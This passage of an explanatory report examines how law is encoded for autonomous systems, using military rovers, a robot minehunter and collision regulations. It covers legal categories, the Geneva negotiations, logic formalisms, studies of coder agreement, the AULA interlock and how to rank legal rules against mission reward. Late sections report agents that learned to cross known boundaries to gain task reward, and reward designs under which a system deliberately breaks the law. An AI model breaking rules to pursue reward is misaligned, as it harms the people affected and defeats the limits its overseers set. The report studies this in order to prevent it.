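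*Fixed prohibitions* are the easiest to check. The cluster munitions convention exempts some weapons from its ban, but only if they contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and designed to find and strike a single target, with electronics that destroy or deactivate them if they fail. A storekeeper can check this against a data sheet before the mission. But even a fixed prohibition can depend on why a weapon is held. The treaty on anti-personnel mines lets its members keep a minimum number for training in mine clearance, so a bomb-disposal school may lawfully own mines that an infantry unit may not.

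*Classifications* require someone to put a thing or person into a legal category. The standard example is deciding whether an object is a military objective. Under Additional Protocol I, an object may qualify through its nature, location, purpose or use. Software that recognises tanks can help with nature, because a tank is military whatever it is doing. Purpose means intended future use, and a picture of a school cannot show that an armed group plans to move in.

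*Open standards* require people to do what is reasonable or feasible in the circumstances. Buying a rover can change what such a standard requires. If the only way to look inside a flat is to send a soldier past a suspected bomb, looking may not be feasible. Once the team has a rover that can look inside safely, looking is probably feasible, and the team may have to do it.

*Balancing tests* require judging whether one thing is too great in relation to another, such as incidental harm in relation to military advantage under IHL. Privacy law has them too. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a search of someone's home must be proportionate to its aim.

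A single treaty article often contains several of these forms, so the sorting has to go clause by clause. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their objectives are not civilian, which combines an open standard with a classification. It also forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm, which is a balancing test.

People can also turn a requirement that is hard for a machine to check into one that is easier. For example, a bomb-disposal expert might decide that reasonable care means nobody is within 50 metres when the disruptor fires, and a rover can check that distance. But the expert chose 50 metres for a particular street and type of bomb, and it could be wrong behind a thick wall or beside a gas main. The GGE's December 2025 draft relies heavily on the same technique, proposing limits on the types of target, the duration and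 area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon may undertake on its own. A machine could check most of those limits once somebody had chosen the values.

### Words with no settled edge

Some classifications are difficult even when everyone agrees on the facts. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the *open texture* of law, borrowing a term from Friedrich Waismann. His example was a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but people can argue over roller skates or a toy car, and more information about the skates won't settle the argument. Legislators can't foresee every case, so when they use general words, someone has to choose how the rule applies to unclear cases.

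Under IHL, civilians lose their protection if they participate directly in hostilities. This rule has the same problem, because the treaties don't define direct participation. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance that sets three conditions. The act must be likely to cause harm of a certain seriousness, it must cause that harm directly (generally in one causal step), and it must be intended to support one side against the other.

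Suppose the rover enters a kitchen and finds somebody assembling a bomb. Under the ICRC's guidance, planting the bomb would be direct participation, but assembling it in a workshop is not, because further steps separate the assembly from the explosion. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, criticised that distinction as too generous to bomb-makers. A better camera could show the team exactly which components are on the table, but the ICRC and Schmitt would still disagree about whether soldiers may attack the person.

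Other cases are hard to detect as well as classify. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, lists acting as a lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone and carrying supplies to combat units. These activities can all amount to direct participation in hostilities, but they can also look like ordinary civilian life.

A designer might train software on examples labelled by lawyers instead of writing a definition. This could work for the clear cases, but the software would reproduce the view of whichever lawyers labelled the bomb-maker, and a user might never learn that the point was disputed. The article suggests a more cautious design, which treats everyone in these doubtful categories as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence otherwise. This is much easier to check, and it is lawful because IHL permits attacks on people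 who take a direct part but doesn't require them. The drawback is that the system will sometimes not attack someone who really is a lookout.

### Whether machines can apply distinction

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that these problems are severe enough to make the weapons unlawful. One argument is that a machine faces "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, because it can't read the small cues that show someone is surrendering, badly wounded or just a farmer with a rifle. Another is that some systems behave too unpredictably for anyone to direct them at a specific target.

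Defenders reply that distinction governs attacks, so the lawfulness of a system depends mostly on where and how people use it. *Bombs, Bots* argues that many autonomous weapons are built to destroy equipment, and that recognising a warship or an incoming missile is fairly simple. Surrender is also easier to recognise than critics suggest, because the law protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, and software can learn to recognise raised hands or a white flag. In a civil war without uniforms, neither a soldier nor a machine can tell fighters from civilians by sight, so both would have to hold fire until someone did something hostile.

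The law also judges people on what they could reasonably have known. This principle, the Rendulic rule, is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whom a US tribunal at Nuremberg tried after the Second World War. An infantryman in a trench can see that an enemy is unconscious, while a pilot overhead often can't, so the law expects more of the infantryman. On this view, a drone with poor sensors is lawful in some places but not in others.

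The article tests its position on an imaginary command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work inside among the soldiers, and the article assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably also shoot three to five civilians, because its software mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article concludes that if the bomb is lawful, so is the drone, and that the commander would have to prefer the drone because fewer civilians would die.

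The article argues that a drone is not an agent and can't attack anybody; only the commander attacks, and the commander's target is the building. This is meant to answer the obvious objection that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally, while the drone aims at them.

This answer is weaker than it looks. If everything the drone does is part of the commander's attack, then that attack includes shots aimed at individual people the software has picked out. IHL excuses honest mistakes about who is a civilian, but here the commander expects the mistakes before launching the drone. The example also assumes somebody knows that the number will be three to five in that building on that day.

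The reply is still right that no general ban follows from distinction alone. It is most convincing for weapons aimed at equipment in places with few civilians, and least convincing for weapons that pick out people in a city. It also puts a heavy burden on whoever deploys the system to know how often the system errs in surroundings like those where it will be used.

Shany and Shereshevsky raise an objection to autonomous weapons that better recognition would not resolve. They accept, for the sake of argument, that machines might follow the law more precisely than soldiers do. But the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets without requiring them to, and a soldier can decide not to. An autonomous weapon might use force every time the law allowed it. A designer could partly address this by setting stricter limits than the law does, as rules of engagement already do. But those limits would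 apply to kinds of cases someone had anticipated, and the mercy Shany and Shereshevsky have in mind is often a response to one person at one moment.

### The rules under negotiation in Geneva

States have discussed whether autonomous weapons need their own law for more than ten years, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

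On 4 September 2026 the GGE agreed a set of elements for a future instrument. The group's Dutch chair outlined them at a meeting later that month, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include a description of the weapons, the application of IHL to them, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The December 2025 draft is therefore a better guide to what the group discussed than to what it agreed.

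Governments also interpret the agreed words differently. A United Nations transcript records Turkey's understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL. Russia holds that human control matters, but that each state should choose what form that control takes.

Even the description of the weapons is unsettled. It covers a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Without that requirement, a sensor might count as part of a weapon system simply because it can feed data to one, and might then need a legal review. An unarmed search rover would fall outside the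 description on its own, but its status would be much less clear if the team linked its camera to a network that included an autonomous weapon.

The CCW's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the elements. Peru's ambassador proposed thirty days of negotiations and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries wanted a draft in 2027. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (Reuters, 2026, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*). The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November, following hours of argument over a few words.

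The decision requires the GGE to draw up an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, but it doesn't require any government to change, test or withdraw a weapon. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will decide only after the drafting is finished whether the text will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Russia maintained that IHL already governs these weapons, while most participating governments thought the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

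The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules, and it repeated its call for them. In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2026) had proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. Under such rules, the machine would no longer have to make many of the hardest classifications, such as whether a person was taking a direct part in hostilities or whether an army was using a civilian truck that day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called the September text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it did not reflect all the progress made.

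The conference does not change the rover team's inventory, though a sensible lawyer would add an entry for the Geneva text, mark it as not yet law and review it in 2028.

### Assigning the checks for a search rover

The table applies the sorting to the rover in the foreign town. It lists who makes each check: the rover, a person before the mission, a person during it, or the organisation behind the team. Disabling a bomb is not an attack, so most of the entries come from the general duty of care towards civilians, from human rights and domestic law, and from the mandate.

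| Requirement | Form | Who checks | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the area that the host government's consent covers | Fixed limit | Machine | Compares its position with a boundary the team has loaded |
| Carry no munition that the United Kingdom's treaties ban | Fixed prohibition | Organisation | Screens its stock before issuing anything |
| Apply the right body of law, for armed conflict or policing | Classification | Person beforehand | The commander takes legal advice and selects the rules |
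| Fire the disruptor only when nobody is within the danger distance | Open standard, which an expert has turned into a number | Machine | Blocks firing if it detects a person or its sensors fail |
| Give residents a reasonable time to leave | Open standard | Person at the time | The operator judges the state of the bomb and the residents' progress |
| Respect the privacy of a flat that may be occupied | Balancing test | Person at the time | The rover stops at the door and sends its readings |
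| Avoid needless damage when choosing to disrupt the bomb in place or move it | Balancing test | Person at the time | The operator compares the risks to people and homes |
| Care for any wounded person the rover finds | Open standard | Person at the time | The rover reports the location and the team decides how to reach them |
| Treat someone who disables the rover according to their legal status | Classification | Person at the time | The rover reports what happened and makes no judgement of status |
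| Avoid unlawful help with a partner's strike | Fixed prohibition with a disputed edge | Person beforehand | A lawyer sets what the team may share and for what use |
| Keep footage of homes no longer than necessary | Open standard | Organisation | Sets a deletion date and audits it |
| Investigate effectively if a search may have broken the law | Open standard | Organisation | Preserves the records and appoints an investigator |

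The rover makes only two of these checks by itself, and a person has to supply the boundary for one and the distance for the other first. The distance check is the riskier of the two. If a resident is trapped 20 metres from a bomb with a running timer, a block on firing would stop the one action that might save them. The team would need to let a named person lift the block.

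## Turning legal text into rules a machine can run

The search rover's two automatic checks only compare a measurement with a limit that a person supplied. Most legal rules are harder to encode because they have exceptions, depend on other rules and apply over time. The rules in the Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) have all of these features, and several teams of engineers have encoded them. They apply to warships as well as merchant ships.

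Suppose a robot minehunting boat like the Royal Navy's *Ariadne* is on its way home when a cargo ship approaches from the right. Rule 15 applies when two power-driven vessels are crossing and might collide. The vessel with the other on its right must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid passing in front, so the minehunter must give way.

### From the text to a formula

Anyone turning a legal text into code must first decide which version to use. Governments adopted the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea in October 1972, and they came into force in July 1977. They have been amended several times since. Code based on a copy from the 1990s, for example, would have no rule for wing-in-ground craft, which were added by the 2001 amendments. These craft fly just above the water and must keep clear of other vessels when they take off, land or fly near the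 surface.

The next step is to define the terms. Even for a one-sentence rule, this means reading much of the rest of the regulations. A yacht with its sails up counts as power-driven if it is also using its engine, so software that looks for sails could apply the wrong rule. The crossing rule also covers only vessels in sight of one another. In fog a different rule applies, and neither vessel may simply hold its course and leave the other to give way.

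The encoder can then write the rule in *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission. If *p* is an action, O(*p*) means that someone must do it and P(*p*) means that they may. One line connects the two:

$$P(p) \leftrightarrow \neg O(\neg p)$$

This means someone may do something exactly when they have no obligation to refrain from it. The crossing rule gives the minehunter the obligation O(keep clear), and Rule 17 obliges the cargo ship to hold its course and speed. If the minehunter clearly isn't giving way, the cargo ship *may* manoeuvre, and it *must* do so once the two are so close that the minehunter can't prevent a collision on its own. Code that recorded only which manoeuvres were allowed would treat these two cases the same.

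The crossing rule has exceptions too. Under Rule 18, ordinary power-driven vessels must keep out of the way of a vessel that is clearing mines. If the minehunter were at work and not on its way home, the cargo ship would have to give way, even though it was approaching from the right. Encoders can handle this with *defeasible* rules, which hold unless a stronger rule defeats them:

$$r_{15}: \text{crossing, other on right} \Rightarrow O(\text{keep clear}); \quad r_{18}: \text{clearing mines} \Rightarrow \neg O(\text{keep clear}); \quad r_{18} > r_{15}$$

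The first rule normally requires the boat to keep clear, the second removes that duty while the boat is clearing mines, and the last part gives the second rule priority when both apply. Without that priority, Defeasible Deontic Logic, which combines the two kinds of logic, would reach no conclusion.

An alternative is to write each exception into the conditions of the main rule, as *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) does for road traffic. The main rule would then begin "if the vessels are crossing and the boat is not clearing mines". This is simple for one exception, but each new one requires editing the main rule, and eventually the code no longer resembles the legal text. A lawyer can more easily compare separate rules with the legal text, as long as the priorities between them are correct.

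Timing matters as well, because the vessel that gives way must act early. *Temporal logic* adds operators for conditions over time. Its simplest versions can express the order of events but not how long they last, so *TR2MTL* (2024), which uses a language model to translate road traffic rules into formulas, adopts a version with time limits. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, also use time limits. Slightly simplified, their crossing rule is:

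$$G\big(\text{crossing persists} \Rightarrow F_{[0,\;t_r+t_m]}(\text{give-way turn}) \wedge F_{[t_r,\;t_r+2t_m]}(\neg\,\text{collision possible})\big)$$

*G* means "at all times", *F* means "at least once during the period shown", $t_r$ is the reaction time and $t_m$ is the time for one manoeuvre. So whenever a crossing encounter persists, the boat must make its turn within the reaction time plus one manoeuvre time, and the danger of collision must end within the reaction time plus two manoeuvre times. The formula replaces "early" with two durations, which an engineer has to choose.

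### Linking the words to sensors

The minehunter can't use the formula to determine whether a ship is crossing until someone connects each term to a measurement or a record.

| Term | What the boat could use | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Power-driven | Its own engine state; the other vessel's lights, shapes and radio transponder | No threshold needed |
| Crossing | The other vessel's bearing and heading | Partly the regulations, partly the engineer |
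| Risk of collision | Predicted paths if both vessels keep their course and speed | The engineer |
| Clearing mines | The boat's own mission record | No threshold, but somebody must keep the record current |
| If the circumstances allow | Charts, depth and nearby traffic | No agreed measure |

*Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives exact values for classifying encounters between vessels. Another vessel is in the head-on sector if it is within 10° of straight ahead, and in the crossing sector if it is between 10° and 112.5° to the right. For the encounter to count as head-on or crossing, the other vessel's heading must also fit, there must be a risk of collision, and all these conditions must hold throughout a window from 1 to 2.5 seconds ahead. The window is short because the team used vessels 1 and 2.6 metres long. A full-sized ship would need a much longer one.

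The 112.5° figure comes from the regulations, which treat a vessel coming up from further behind as overtaking. The 10° figure is an engineer's choice, because the regulations refer only to vessels on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses", and another engineer could reasonably choose 5°.

This choice can change what the boat has to do. Suppose the cargo ship is coming the other way, slightly to the left of straight ahead. At 12° to the left, the encounter is a crossing, so the cargo ship gives way and the minehunter holds its course. At 8°, it is head-on, and both must turn right. A sensor error of 4° would therefore change the minehunter's duty.

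The law requires a vessel in any doubt about whether an encounter is head-on to assume that it is. Dietrich and colleagues' method can detect this doubt by considering all the positions and headings that the other vessel could plausibly reach and calculating the best and worst case for each condition. If a condition holds in one case and fails in the other, the answer is uncertain, and the code can apply the legal default.

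Other edge cases are easier to miss. A vessel that starts to overtake another must keep clear until it is well past, even if its bearing changes so that it looks like a crossing vessel. Code that checks only the current angles would assign this duty to the wrong vessel mid-encounter, so the boat's software has to record how the encounter began. Tests should also cover fog coming down during an encounter, and the minehunter finishing its mine clearance while a ship is approaching.

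### Which collision rules resist encoding

Krasowski and Althoff used their formulas to control a simulated vessel. The vessel learned by trial and error to reach its destination, while software removed any action that would break a formula before the vessel could choose it. In tests on critical traffic situations, it never broke the formalised rules and never collided. Vessels that received rewards for following the rules, but trained without this filter, often broke the rules and collided, even after training.

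This is good evidence that a machine can reliably follow formulas like these, but in several places the formulas don't quite match the law. The regulations require a *safe speed*, which depends on visibility, traffic, sea conditions and how quickly the vessel can stop. The formulas replace this with a fixed maximum speed. The simulated vessel could not exceed that maximum anyway, so Krasowski and Althoff left the rule out of the set they enforced.

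They also treat a right turn as compulsory for a vessel that gives way in a crossing encounter. The regulations require a right turn in a head-on encounter, but the crossing rule requires only that the vessel keep clear and, where possible, avoid passing in front, so slowing down may be enough. The cargo ship also loses its permission to act early, because a vessel that should hold its course must do so until the other one moves or an emergency begins. A boat that followed these stricter rules would usually stay within the law, but it might reject the best lawful manoeuvre, for example if the water to its right was shallow.

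They interpreted the emergency rule as requiring a vessel in an emergency to minimise the risk of collision, but the regulations don't define how to measure that risk. They concluded that they could not specify the requirement formally or verify that the vessel met it. Instead, they wrote three manoeuvres for different situations: turn by 90°, speed up, or steer behind the other vessel.

None of their formulas mentions *good seamanship*. The regulations require it in any action to avoid a collision, and they hold crews responsible for neglecting any precaution required by the ordinary practice of seamen. These duties refer to professional habits, including unwritten precautions. In England, a judge hearing a collision case can sit with experienced mariners as advisers, because legal training is not enough to decide what a competent sailor would have done.

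Some engineers have tried *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement such as "the turn was early" can be partly true, say to degree 0.7. This avoids a sudden jump between early and late, but someone still has to decide which turn scores 0.7. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes such attempts and concludes that checking whether algorithms interpret the regulations reliably is still a major challenge. Human crews are an imperfect standard too. The review cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of the regulations were the largest contributing factor.

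The regulations assign duties between pairs of vessels, so a third vessel can make those duties contradictory. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vessel being overtaken by one ship while another crosses from its right. It must hold its course for the overtaking ship and turn away for the crossing one. The regulations put avoiding a collision above strict compliance with these rules, but they don't specify which of the two duties should give way. Krasowski and Althoff avoided the problem by allowing only two vessels.

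Lercher and colleagues instead let regulators rank only the requirements that the law ranks. Their software may choose a manoeuvre that does worse on one requirement if it does better on a more important one. If neither requirement outranks the other, the software treats both manoeuvres as legally acceptable. In tests on seven encounters with two to four vessels, they could show for every broken rule either that a higher-ranked or unranked requirement had forced the breach or that no available manoeuvre would have satisfied the rule. This gives an investigator an explanation, but it doesn't settle what the law requires in a three-ship encounter. That question has become more pressing because governments adopted a code in 2026 that requires autonomous ships to follow the regulations.

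### When several people encode the same law

Two encodings of the same rule can look reasonable and still differ. Krasowski and Althoff's formula allows the boat to make its turn immediately, while *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), which formalises the same three give-way rules, allows the turn only after a set delay. To find out how common such differences are, researchers have asked several people to encode the same statute and compared their encodings.

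An Australian team ran the first such experiment in late 2020. Three legally trained research assistants, all with experience encoding legislation, translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into Defeasible Deontic Logic. An encoder first writes *atoms*, basic statements that are either true or false, such as "copyright subsists in the work", and then combines them into rules.

In the first week the three worked without contact on the exceptions for research, criticism, parody and news reporting. In the second week they spent two hours agreeing on a shared list of atoms, then worked alone on the sections that define copyright and its infringement. The team measured agreement between two people by dividing the number of atoms or rules they shared by the average number each had written.

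Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, studied this with two groups of four law students in Dhaka. They trained the students in a four-step method: define the atoms, identify obligations and permissions, find the if-then structure, and write the rules in logic. To define an atom, the students split a sentence into its subject, verb and object and joined them in a fixed order. The groups first encoded the sections on copyright and infringement while researchers monitored them, then encoded the exceptions independently.

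| | Three coders, no contact | Three coders, shared atoms | Two groups, independent | Two groups, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms that matched | 4.3% | 57.6% | 46.8% | 88.9% |
| Atoms after adjustment | 39.6% | 84.9% | 58.2% | about 98% |
| Rules that matched | 0% | 1.0% | 18.1% | 86.7% |
| Rules after adjustment | 16.9% | 38.7% | 37.5% | about 97% |

The adjusted figures exclude differences that don't matter. The Australian team standardised names, tenses and the structure of rules. Bhuiyan and colleagues also matched atoms and rules by hand if they had the same meaning, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.

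Some of the disagreement was harmless, since a machine will reach the same answer whether "If A or B, then C" is written as one rule or two. Other differences could change a legal result. One coder kept "research" and "study" as separate atoms, but another combined them, although an Australian court had considered the two words separately. The coders also disagreed about whether a list of matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider created obligations. In Dhaka, some students, none of them native English speakers, misunderstood the conditions and consequences of a rule.

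The independent results are a better guide than the monitored ones to what a defence contractor should expect from two teams working separately. Working independently, the groups agreed on only 37.5% of rules, even after matching by meaning. The monitored results look impressive, but the researchers were present to help, and members of each group could correct each other before agreement between groups was measured. Both experiments were also very small, and the second used different people, so its better figures can't show how much the method itself helped.

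Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. Bhuiyan and colleagues' worked example encodes a section that begins by defining copyright "unless the contrary intention appears". Lawyers normally read this phrase as a warning that the word may have another meaning elsewhere in the Act, but the example encodes it as a rule that copyright does not exist if a contrary intention appears. Two groups that learned from this example might agree completely because they made the same mistake.

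It would make sense for two teams to encode the important rules of a legal layer separately, then run both versions on the same situations. If the versions produce different orders for the minehunter, a lawyer can examine that case. Comparing the orders avoids flagging harmless differences in wording, but it won't catch a mistake that both teams made.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

An encoded rule also needs a way to control a system and stay connected to the legal text. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a design for this called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA).

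Under AULA, an organisation enters each AI system in an independent registry that links the system to an identified legal person. The organisation then attaches *smart legal instruments*, legal documents such as contracts, mandates or military orders whose clauses can have code beside them. The *legal interlock*, a component separate from the AI model, checks each relevant action against these clauses before the system carries it out. The interlock can allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person or forward it to a central service.

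A rule engine handles fixed clauses, such as a spending limit or an expiry date. It always gives the same answer to the same input, so an investigator can rerun a decision. For clauses that need interpretation, the document names an evaluator, who may be a person, a language model or both. By default, the evaluator's opinion informs the decision but does not settle it. A machine-learning component can make the outcome stricter, but it cannot turn a denial into permission.

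The code paired with a clause can differ in meaning from the clause. Blycha and colleagues imagine an agent that buys cinema tickets and must act "as a good agent". The code requires it to check in five times a day for instructions and to buy nothing if nobody answers. This avoids the problem of open texture because nobody has to reduce "good" to a formula.

A navy could treat good seamanship in the same way. The written order would keep the phrase, and the code might require the minehunter to slow down and call an operator whenever it detects three other vessels within a mile. But the boat could obey the code every time and still behave in a way no competent sailor would. Under AULA, an evaluator at the time, or a responsible person or court afterwards, judges whether the boat showed good seamanship, so a record of "allow" decisions would show only that it had followed the code.

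The paper's main defence example is a fictional exercise called Operation ACME VIGIL, in which a military drone searches for people in the mountains. A planner writes the mission plan in the usual format for military orders and adds code to particular paragraphs. Each piece of code specifies a condition, what the drone may or may not do, and what notice it must give. The plan takes effect when an officer approves it, and the registry records who did.

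Four of the coded clauses run on a dedicated chip inside the drone, because mountains are likely to block its radio link. The chip tests every manoeuvre and stops any that would break a clause, whether or not the drone is in contact. Two more clauses run on the central service, which applies them to the drone's records once the link returns. If commanders cancel the mission while the drone is out of contact, the order can't reach it. The drone's authority then ends only when it reaches the limits set in the plan, so a planner who expects long gaps in contact should set short limits.

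AULA is a design. Simulations are under way, but Blycha and colleagues have no results yet. The nearest evidence they cite is a study in which Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino tested a fixed layer of rules around chatbots that give government advice. Across about 12,600 responses, the layer improved all four models tested. However, Kereopa-Yorke and Praino limited their recommendations to single answers and excluded agents that act over many steps, the kind of system AULA is meant for.

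Blycha and colleagues suggest that rules of engagement could become clauses too, but they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They accept that a commander and a legal officer must still judge distinction and proportionality. They warn that poorly drafted clauses could do more harm than they prevent, since the interlock does not limit anything the clauses omit.

### Signs that an encoding has failed

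A reviewer can often find missed exceptions by searching the legal text for words such as "unless", "except" and "notwithstanding" and checking that each has a counterpart in the code. This won't find exceptions in a different part of the law, such as the one for mine clearance. If someone encoded that exception but forgot to set its priority, the rule engine would reach no conclusion, and an engineer would probably notice. If nobody encoded it, the minehunter would abandon its work whenever a ship approached from the right, without reporting an error. Once the system is in use, the clearest sign of a missed exception is that operators keep overriding the same rule in the same kind of situation.

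Outdated rules are harder to notice, because the code still runs normally after the law changes. A decision record that doesn't identify the version of the law is a warning sign. Blycha and colleagues argue that a record needs two dates, the date when a provision applied to an action and the date of the version in force when someone evaluated it. Suppose a boat acts lawfully in March, and in June the legislature changes the rule with effect from January. An investigator in July would need both dates to see that the boat had followed the law as it stood in March. Some governments make this easier. Australia's official register, for example, can supply software with national legislation as it stood on any given date. But most registers don't notify machines when a law changes, so someone has to keep checking.

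Some legal terms have no sensor or database that can show whether they apply, so engineers tend to use a constant or a substitute, as Krasowski and Althoff did for safe speed. One way to find these terms is to search the system's logs for conditions whose value never changes. If the minehunter's log records mine clearance all day, including on the way home, someone has probably forgotten to switch that setting off, and the boat will navigate as if other ships must give way when they have no duty to.

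A substitute value that varies from case to case is more dangerous than a fixed one, because it looks like real data. Australia's "robodebt" scheme checked for welfare overpayments. The law based payments on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the system often had only annual income from tax records, so it divided the total evenly across the year. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have been earning all year. Members of a review tribunal began rejecting debts calculated this way in 2017, but the government did not abandon the method until late 2019. By then it had raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts, and a later class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

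## Ranking the law against the mission goal

The software that chooses a system's actions is designed to complete a mission as well as follow the law, so even a perfect encoding of the law doesn't determine what the system will do. Someone has to decide how to combine the two. Suppose the minehunter is on its way home and again meets a cargo ship approaching from its right. It can cut across the cargo ship's bow, which is quicker but breaks the crossing rule, or give way and arrive later. The designer scores the shortcut at 10 for mission success and giving way at 6.

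In the formulas below, *R*(*a*) is the mission reward for an action *a*, and *V*(*a*) measures how far the action violates the law. *V*(*a*) is 0 for giving way and 1 for the shortcut.

### Four designs and one crossing

The simplest design subtracts a *penalty* for violations and takes the action with the highest total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \big[R(a) - \lambda V(a)\big]$$

With a penalty λ of 3, the shortcut still wins 7 to 6, but with a penalty of 5 it loses 5 to 6. If the navy then doubles the mission rewards because it wants its boats back sooner, the shortcut scores 20 − 5 = 15 against 12, and the boat breaks the law again even though the rule and the penalty haven't changed. To work, the penalty has to exceed the extra mission reward for breaking the law, which was 4 before the rewards doubled and 8 afterward.

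A *cap* limits the average rate of violations. Engineers call this a constrained Markov decision process, a model of decisions under chance with a ceiling on some expected cost. The software looks for the policy π, a way of choosing actions in every situation, that earns the most while staying under the ceiling *d*:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[V] \le d$$

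With a cap of 5%, the best policy takes the shortcut in one encounter out of 20 and earns 6.2 on average. Doubling the mission rewards doesn't change how often it takes the shortcut. Software often enforces a cap with a penalty that automatically rises while violations are too frequent and falls when they are rare. Here the penalty would settle at 4, where the two options tie, and at 8 after the doubling. A cap therefore avoids the main weakness of a fixed penalty, but the boat still deliberately breaks the law in 5% of encounters, and the collision regulations contain no such allowance.

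A *lexicographic order* works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. The software finds the actions with the least violation and only then compares their mission rewards:

$$A_1 = \arg\min_a V(a), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A_1} R(a)$$

A *veto* removes every unlawful action before the software compares anything:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \,:\, V(a) = 0} R(a)$$

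Under either design, the boat gives way, however large the reward for the shortcut. The designs differ only when no lawful action is available.

Suppose another ship is overtaking the minehunter at the same time, so it must both hold its course and speed and keep clear. The designer scores the violation at 3 for carrying on, 2 for stopping and 1 for turning right. With the order, the boat turns right. With the veto, it has no permitted action, and the usual fallback is to stop. But stopping breaches the duty to hold its speed, and the designer scored it as a worse violation than turning right.

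| Design | Shortcut worth 10, giving way worth 6 | Mission rewards doubled | Every option unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 | Takes the shortcut | Takes the shortcut | Depends on the rewards |
| Penalty of 5 | Gives way | Takes the shortcut | Depends on the rewards |
| Cap of 5% | Takes the shortcut once in 20 encounters | No change | Counts the breach against the 5% |
| Lexicographic order | Gives way | Gives way | Turns right, the least violation |
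| Veto | Gives way | Gives way | Stops, and so breaches a duty |

### Evidence on penalties

The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) advises against using penalties to make an agent obey the law. If the mission reward has no upper limit, a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either, because an agent facing a loss of 10 could reduce it to 0 by breaking the law, and a second violation would bring no further penalty.

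A system with many rules needs a weight for each one. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) note in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that these weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misread. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) describes a humanoid robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, giving the largest negative score to harming a human. According to Nallur, a small change in the code, even a typo, could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

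Penalties can still help in training. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that rewarding agents for finishing tasks could teach them to cross boundaries even when they had been given the relevant requirements. The researchers then subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every run that contained a violation. After this training, the agents committed fewer profitable violations than at the start and did more authorised work. However, every task could be finished lawfully, so the agents never had to choose between violations.

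In Krasowski and Althoff's simulation, the filter on actions, in effect a veto, prevented violations that rewards for compliance often failed to prevent. Better training can narrow the gap. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* describes software that searches for encounters in which a vessel breaks the rules and then trains the vessel on them, which made its compliance more consistent. Such training makes violations less likely, but the vessel can still take actions that a veto would block.

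### What an average can hide

A cap on average violations raises a question of fairness as well as safety. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally common situations. A cautious plan never breaks a limit in situation A and breaks one 10% of the time in situation B. It meets a 5% cap on average, but every violation falls in B. If the cap has to hold in each situation separately, the planner must put off the decision in B instead of using the cautious plan, which lowers its average reward from 0.80 to 0.55. The stricter reading fits the law better, because an air force can't excuse unlawful strikes in one town with its clean record in another.

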